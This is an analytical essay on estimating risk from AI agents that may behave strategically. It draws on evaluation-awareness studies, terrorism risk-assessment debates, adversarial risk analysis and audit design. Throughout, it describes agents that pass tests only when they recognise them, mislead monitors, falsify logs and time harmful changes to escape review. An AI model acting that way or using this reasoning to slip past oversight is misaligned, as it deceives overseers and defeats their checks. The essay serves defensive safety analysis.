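Technicians would probably catch the alarm in the third column, since it misses degraded tanks. The alarm in the last column is worse in practice because every check on a normal or degraded tank would confirm its table. An agent that reports honestly except when the truth would get it shut down produces errors of this kind.

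An analyst can add a root node for whether the alarm works. If the prior probability is 5% that the alarm is useless, meaning it sounds with probability 0.01 in every state, then the chance of a runaway after ten silent minutes is 0.19%. That is about nine times the figure for a trusted alarm, and nine tenths of the 0.19% comes from the case in which the alarm is useless. The silence provides little evidence about whether the alarm works, since it raises the probability that the alarm is useless only from 5% to 5.7%. The result therefore depends on the prior for dishonesty, here 5%, which has to come from another source.

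### A hundred passed tests

For an AI agent, the obvious place to get it is testing. Call an agent strategic if it adjusts its behaviour to what it expects its overseers to see, and suppose the prior probability of this is 5%. A well-behaved agent passes each test with probability 0.99 and a strategic one with probability 0.90. After 100 passes in a row,

P(strategic | 100 passes) = 0.05 × 0.90¹⁰⁰ / (0.05 × 0.90¹⁰⁰ + 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰)

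which is about 4 in a million. Each pass is weak evidence, but a hundred of them seem to settle the matter.

Suppose, however, that one strategic agent in ten recognises every test and passes it as reliably as a well-behaved agent does. Passing then cannot tell these agents from well-behaved ones. As the number of tests grows, the other strategic agents drop out of the calculation and the probability settles at

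0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.0052

or about 0.5%. Fifty passes bring it down to 0.56%, the next fifty to 0.52%, and a million more would leave it there. That is nearly 1,400 times the first answer, from a change in one assumption that the test results cannot check. If half of strategic agents recognise every test, the floor is 2.6%. If all of them do, the probability stays at 5% and the tests have no value for this purpose.

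If every strategic agent instead recognises a random 80% of tests, its pass rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.972, and the probability has no floor. A hundred passes leave it at about 0.8%, and about 520 bring it down to 4 in a million. More testing therefore helps against partial recognition, provided that the tests are independent. A hundred variants of one scenario may not be, since an agent may pass them all or fail them all.

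### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in 12 models. Each model read transcripts from a set of 746, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. It answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live system. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

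The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then may well do better. On this evidence, current models recognise tests much better than chance but still fall short of recognising every one.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. In a separate experiment with two questions, six models labelled real coding sessions as tests in about half of their answers. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave well in much of its real work.

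The answers depend heavily on the question. When asked about the motive behind the tasks in two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never said it was to measure its performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always said a test. A single figure for how often a model recognises tests hides such disagreements. About 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written them, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

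These scores are not direct evidence about the one-in-ten assumption above, for three reasons. First, the models answered a direct question, which does not show that they would consider it unprompted. Second, the method assumes that they answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Third, a model may recognise a test without acting on it. Whether models do act on it matters most for a risk estimate, but Li and colleagues left that question out of their study.

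Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, like earlier studies, found that researchers can change safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to awareness of tests. This is evidence of a causal link between test awareness and behaviour, at least in the cases examined. Remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning are a less reliable sign of awareness. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training, but Li and colleagues cite the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview for the point that a model can recognise a test without writing so.

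A model may also behave worse in a test than it would in real work if it takes the scenario for a simulation without consequences. So when models can easily recognise a test, its result may be too favourable or too harsh. None of this work gives the share of strategic agents that would pass every test, so an analyst who needs that number has to assume a value.

### Attackers as chance events

Risk analysts argued at length about intelligent opponents before AI agents existed. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological threats with an event tree adapted from nuclear risk assessment. Experts from the intelligence agencies supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices. That year a contractor showed reviewers slides that described the step from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as generally straightforward. DHS (2008) attached the slides to a later reply.

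The reviewers, a committee of the National Research Council, disagreed. They concluded in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that the method treated terrorists' decisions as random events, which suits natural disasters but not people who observe the defences and look for weak points. The probability that an opponent chooses a course of action, they wrote, "should be an output of analysis, not an input". They also pointed out that a first attack would change all the model's assumptions, so the tree could not simply count further attacks. They advised against using the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

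The committee proposed three replacements. One was a decision model in which the terrorist's choices follow from their aims. Another had three stages: the defender invests, the attacker responds to what is visible, and the defender reacts with whatever the investment made available. The last was a game with randomly varying consequences.

DHS replied that its experts had already taken terrorists' aims into account when they gave their probabilities. It also objected to the alternatives because they assume that terrorists know which choice will do the most damage. Even the US government could not always predict that after a decade of modeling such attacks. A model of a terrorist's choice should be based on the damage the terrorist expects, and nobody has data on that.

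DHS also commissioned two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll seven experts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other methods while keeping probabilities. The committee's position was therefore not a consensus. The poll is weaker evidence about the DHS assessment itself, since the experts were not necessarily familiar with it.

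*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) argues that every probability depends on what the analyst knows. An estimate for a terrorist attack depends on current defences and motives, just as an estimate for a pump failure depends on the pump's maintenance. If the defences change, the analyst must reassess the probability.

This is a fair answer to the objection that such probabilities are meaningless. But someone choosing between ten possible defences then has to assess separately how the attacker would respond to each, which is close to what the committee was asking for.

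### When the attacker does research

Brown and Cox (2011) took the objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, and the attacker's knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong. A less confident attacker might instead copy whatever the experts ranked first, which would make any ranking come true.

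Keeping the assessment secret does not remove the problem. In the paper's main example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 0.3 probability of success, or plan B, with a 0.6 probability. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 by defending against only the plan that is used, or to 200,000 whichever plan is used by defending against both. The attacker wants only to succeed, so on these figures would choose B, and a defender following a conventional analysis would put all the defences against B.

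But the attacker may learn more before acting. If the attacker can research whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they find it would fail and switch to A. Brown and Cox calculate that, when the attacker can do this research, defending only B saves 540,000 lives on average and splitting the defences saves 576,000.

| What the attacker can find out | Defend A | Defend B | Split the defences |
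|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender knows the same things in every row. The best decision changes with what the attacker can learn, which a conventional event tree has no branch for.

By Brown and Cox's numbers, an attack succeeds with probability 0.72 when the attacker can research both plans, compared with 0.6 when the attacker can learn nothing. An attacker who can research both plans sometimes gives up, so attempts become less frequent. Brown and Cox add that this makes the risk lowest, but their numbers do not support that claim.

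An AI agent may be able to research a barrier before acting against it, for example by reading documentation or by trying a harmless action and looking at the error message. The relevant probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then the barrier's PFD after the agent has learned what it can. This can be very different from the PFD beforehand if the agent also chooses when to act.

### Difficulty in place of likelihood

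Nuclear regulators faced the same problem and largely declined to quantify the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission excluded sabotage from the safety goals it set in the 1980s because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Norman Rasmussen, who led the first large reactor risk study, had also come to believe that fault trees and event trees could not quantify malicious acts, because estimates of attack probability could not meet the statistical requirements.

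Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) review this history for Idaho National Laboratory in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*. They warn against inferring an attack frequency from "no attacks in N years". That inference assumes the same factors will keep governing attacks, but opponents' motives change and opponents adapt to changes in the plant.

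Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES), a Sandia method, replaces the likelihood of an attack with its difficulty, so Kaplan and Garrick's triplet becomes scenario, difficulty and consequence. A company could measure this difficulty for an AI agent by hiring a red team and recording how long each route to a loss took.

| Route | Days of expert work | Loss if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
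| 1 | 2 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $1 million |
| 3 | 15 | $200,000 |
| 4 | 40 | $5 million |

Route 3 is harder than route 2 and does less harm, so an opponent who knew both would have no reason to take it, and spending money to defend against it would do little good. If the company changes its system so that route 2 takes 30 days, route 3 becomes worth taking and moves up the list. The analyst repeats this process until the remaining routes are either very hard or fairly harmless.

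The method also changes what belongs in a fault tree. Analysts usually leave out causes that would almost never arise by chance, such as three valves opening in a particular order. An opponent could deliberately open the valves in that order, and only the difficulty of doing so limits its likelihood. Smith and colleagues describe a procedure that uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such actions and then adds them to the fault tree.

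The RIMES ranking gives up likelihood, so it shows which routes are worse than others but, unlike a frequency, cannot show whether the whole system is safe enough. The difficulty scale is also unreliable for AI agents, since a task that takes a person ten days may take a model ten minutes and may be easier still for the next version. Red teams would have to measure difficulty again for each model.

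### Games and adversarial risk analysis

Game theory predicts an opponent's choice from the opponent's interests. In a defender-attacker game, each side has a list of options and a payoff for every combination of choices. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The standard calculation assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, and that each knows the other knows them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes this assumption as unrealistic in security, where opponents conceal what they want.

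David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009 as an alternative. The analyst takes the defender's side only and treats everything unknown about the opponent as a probability distribution. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Describe the opponent's decision: its possible aims, what it knows, and what it can do.
2. Draw one set of aims and beliefs at random from the distributions, and work out what an opponent of that kind would choose.
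3. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which the opponent chooses action a is the estimate of its probability, π(a).
4. For each defence d, calculate the expected loss, Σ π(a) × L(d, a), where L(d, a) is the loss when defence d meets action a. Choose the defence with the lowest.

The analysis therefore produces the probability of an attack, as the National Research Council wanted, and still gives the defender an ordinary expected loss. Analysts can also build the calculation as a Bayesian network, as *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) does.

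For example, suppose a company's agent makes two kinds of change, X and Y, and reviewers have time to check only one kind each day. They catch every harmful change of the kind they check. A harmful change that nobody reviews costs $100,000 if it is an X and $300,000 if it is a Y. The agent will make one harmful change, and it picks the kind for which its gain multiplied by the chance of escaping review is larger. The company does not know the agent's gains, so it treats the ratio of the gain from X to the gain from Y as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

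If the agent thinks reviewers are equally likely to check either kind, it picks X whenever the ratio is above 1, which has probability 1/2. Checking X then leaves an expected loss of 0.5 × $300,000 = $150,000, while checking Y leaves 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000, so the company should check Y.

But the agent may expect this. Suppose it believes that reviewers check Y on three days out of four. It then picks X if 0.75 times the ratio exceeds 0.25, which means the ratio must be above 1/3. The probability of that is 5/6. Checking Y leaves an expected loss of about $83,000, while checking X leaves $50,000, so the advice is now to check X instead of Y.

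With the equilibrium strategy, reviewers don't have to guess what the agent believes. If they choose at random each day, checking Y with probability q and X otherwise, the expected loss is $100,000 × q when the agent picks X and $300,000 × (1 − q) when it picks Y. At q = 0.75, the expected loss is $75,000 whichever the agent picks.

| Company's policy | Agent expects an even chance | Agent expects checks on Y three days in four |
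|---|---|---|
| Always check X | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Always check Y | $50,000 | $83,000 |
| Check Y with probability 0.75 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The random policy costs $25,000 more than the best guess, but its expected loss is never more than $75,000. It works only if the agent cannot predict the draw. Adversarial risk analysis can do slightly better if the company has good reason to favour one column. With even odds on the two, always checking Y has an expected loss of about $67,000.

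The reversal illustrates a regress that Banks and colleagues discuss. To predict the opponent, the defender must model what the opponent thinks the defender will do, and so on. They advise stopping at the level where no more information is available and using a neutral distribution there. Experiments suggest that people rarely reason beyond the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess. Whether this holds for AI agents is an open question, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

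### What a company knows about its agent

Both methods require assumptions about the opponent's aims, options and knowledge. The closest human parallel to an AI agent is probably a dishonest employee, who already has a password and a job to do. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to that case. But an employee has familiar motives, such as money or a grievance, while a company that rents an AI agent has much less basis for judging what the agent might be aiming for.

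Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how much outsiders can infer about an agent's values from its actions. They instructed a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play 36 characters in a simple grid world. Each character combined one of four motives, such as gaining wealth or avoiding danger, with one of nine moral outlooks. Programs trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded steps identified the motive 98% to 100% of the time but the outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. A person may help a stranger out of kindness or in the hope of a later favour, and the act looks the same.

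The exact figures hold for one small model in one game, and they got worse when another model played the characters. The characters were also not trying to hide anything, so the 98% is probably too optimistic for a deceptive agent as well. Infinitely many sets of goals can produce identical behaviour, an underlying theoretical limit that Starace and Soule trace to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000.

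A company can list the tools, accounts and permissions it has given the agent, but not everything the agent could do with them, for the same reasons that a list of failure modes is hard to complete.

The company controls which documents the agent can read, but it also needs to know what the agent believes, including any false beliefs. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that an agent's mistaken beliefs about the world can make deception persist, however severe the real penalties are. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from an undetected violation and loses 20 points from a detected one. If reviewers catch 30% of violations, the agent should expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3 points from a violation, so a game-theoretic model using the true detection rate predicts that it will comply. An agent that believes the rate is 2% expects 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58 points and commits the violation.

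Xu and colleagues prove that such beliefs can be stable, because an agent learns only from the results of its own actions and may be unable to represent the truth. They report that experiments on six model families matched the theory. They also conclude that safety depends on an agent's beliefs and not on the size of rewards, which is a broad claim to base on a simplified model of learning. Even the narrower result is a problem for a game-based risk estimate, because the agent may not act on the payoffs the company has set.

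Unlike analysts of terrorism, developers can run copies of the same agent thousands of times from the same starting point, change one belief or incentive at a time, and record what it does. Højmark and colleagues did this with o3, varying its beliefs about the grader. Such experiments could supply much of the information needed for step 1 of adversarial risk analysis, to the extent that the copies behave in experiments as they would in real use.

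### Worst-case bounds

If the probabilities are too uncertain to choose between, a defender can compare options by their worst outcomes. Brown and Cox recommend this when the attacker's information is unknown. In their example, the worst case is 612,000 deaths for defending A, 342,000 for defending B and 144,000 for splitting the defences. Splitting is the best choice by this rule, and the defender doesn't have to judge which row of the table is true.

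The same approach works for barriers. Suppose an agent makes one harmful attempt a year and faces three barriers: a reviewer who reads its final report (PFD 0.1), a monitor that reads a log the agent writes itself (PFD 0.05), and a permission check in separate software (PFD 0.01). Multiplying the PFDs gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 losses a year. A deceptive agent may be able to mislead the first two, so a cautious analyst sets their PFDs to 1. The bound is then 0.01 losses a year, 200 times the first estimate.

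Even this assumes one attempt a year, but the agent chooses how many attempts to make. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The firmest bound is on the size of the loss. An agent with access to 1,000 customer records cannot leak ten million, regardless of its aims or how often it tries.

DHS's complaint about worst-case models applies here too. Analysts who use them assume the opponent has knowledge and determination that it may not have, and defending against everything is expensive. At a reactor, the most extreme case is the release of all the radioactive material on the site. Smith and colleagues note that analysts can use the difficulty scale to exclude attacks so difficult that they are effectively impossible. To do the same for an AI agent, analysts need to be confident about what the model cannot do.

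A practical compromise is to calculate both the expected loss and the bound. If they lead to the same decision, the company can act without first settling whether the agent is honest. If only the bound is unacceptable, the decision depends on the agent's honesty, and the company can focus on checking that.

### Evidence the agent cannot affect

The best way out is to find readings that do not pass through the agent. In a Bayesian network, a reading e is safe to use in the ordinary way if its probability depends on the true state x and not on what the agent is trying to achieve:

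P(e | x, agent's strategy) = P(e | x)

A log that the agent can edit fails this condition. A mail server's record of what it sent can meet it if the agent has no permission to change the record. So can a bank's list of payments or an alert from another company's security system. The falsified records in the Hugging Face incident show that this distinction matters in practice. A mismatch between the agent's account and the outside record is evidence about the agent's honesty as well as about the event.

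The condition applies to each fact separately. A mail server may correctly record a message's time, size and recipient even when the message's text is misleading. An analyst should give the recorded time, size and recipient their ordinary likelihoods and treat the text as the agent's own statement.

Checks on finished work can get below the floor that tests leave. Recall the agent with a 0.5% chance of being strategic after any number of passed tests. Suppose such an agent does something harmful in 1% of its real tasks, and that auditors who compare a finished task with outside records detect 80% of the harm, with no false findings. Each clean audit then has a probability of 0.992 for a strategic agent and 1 for a well-behaved one. After 500 clean audits of randomly chosen tasks, the probability falls to

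0.0052 × 0.992⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. The audits succeed where the tests fail because the tasks were real, so there was no test for the agent to recognise.

Auditing a sample of tasks works only if the harm is frequent enough to appear in the sample. An agent that does harm in one task in 100,000 would almost certainly pass all 500 audits, and the estimate would stay at 0.5%. Clean audits put an upper bound on how often the agent has likely been doing harm, but they reveal little about an agent that is waiting for a rare opportunity. The company has to rely on permission checks and limits on the damage a single failure can do to protect itself from such an agent.
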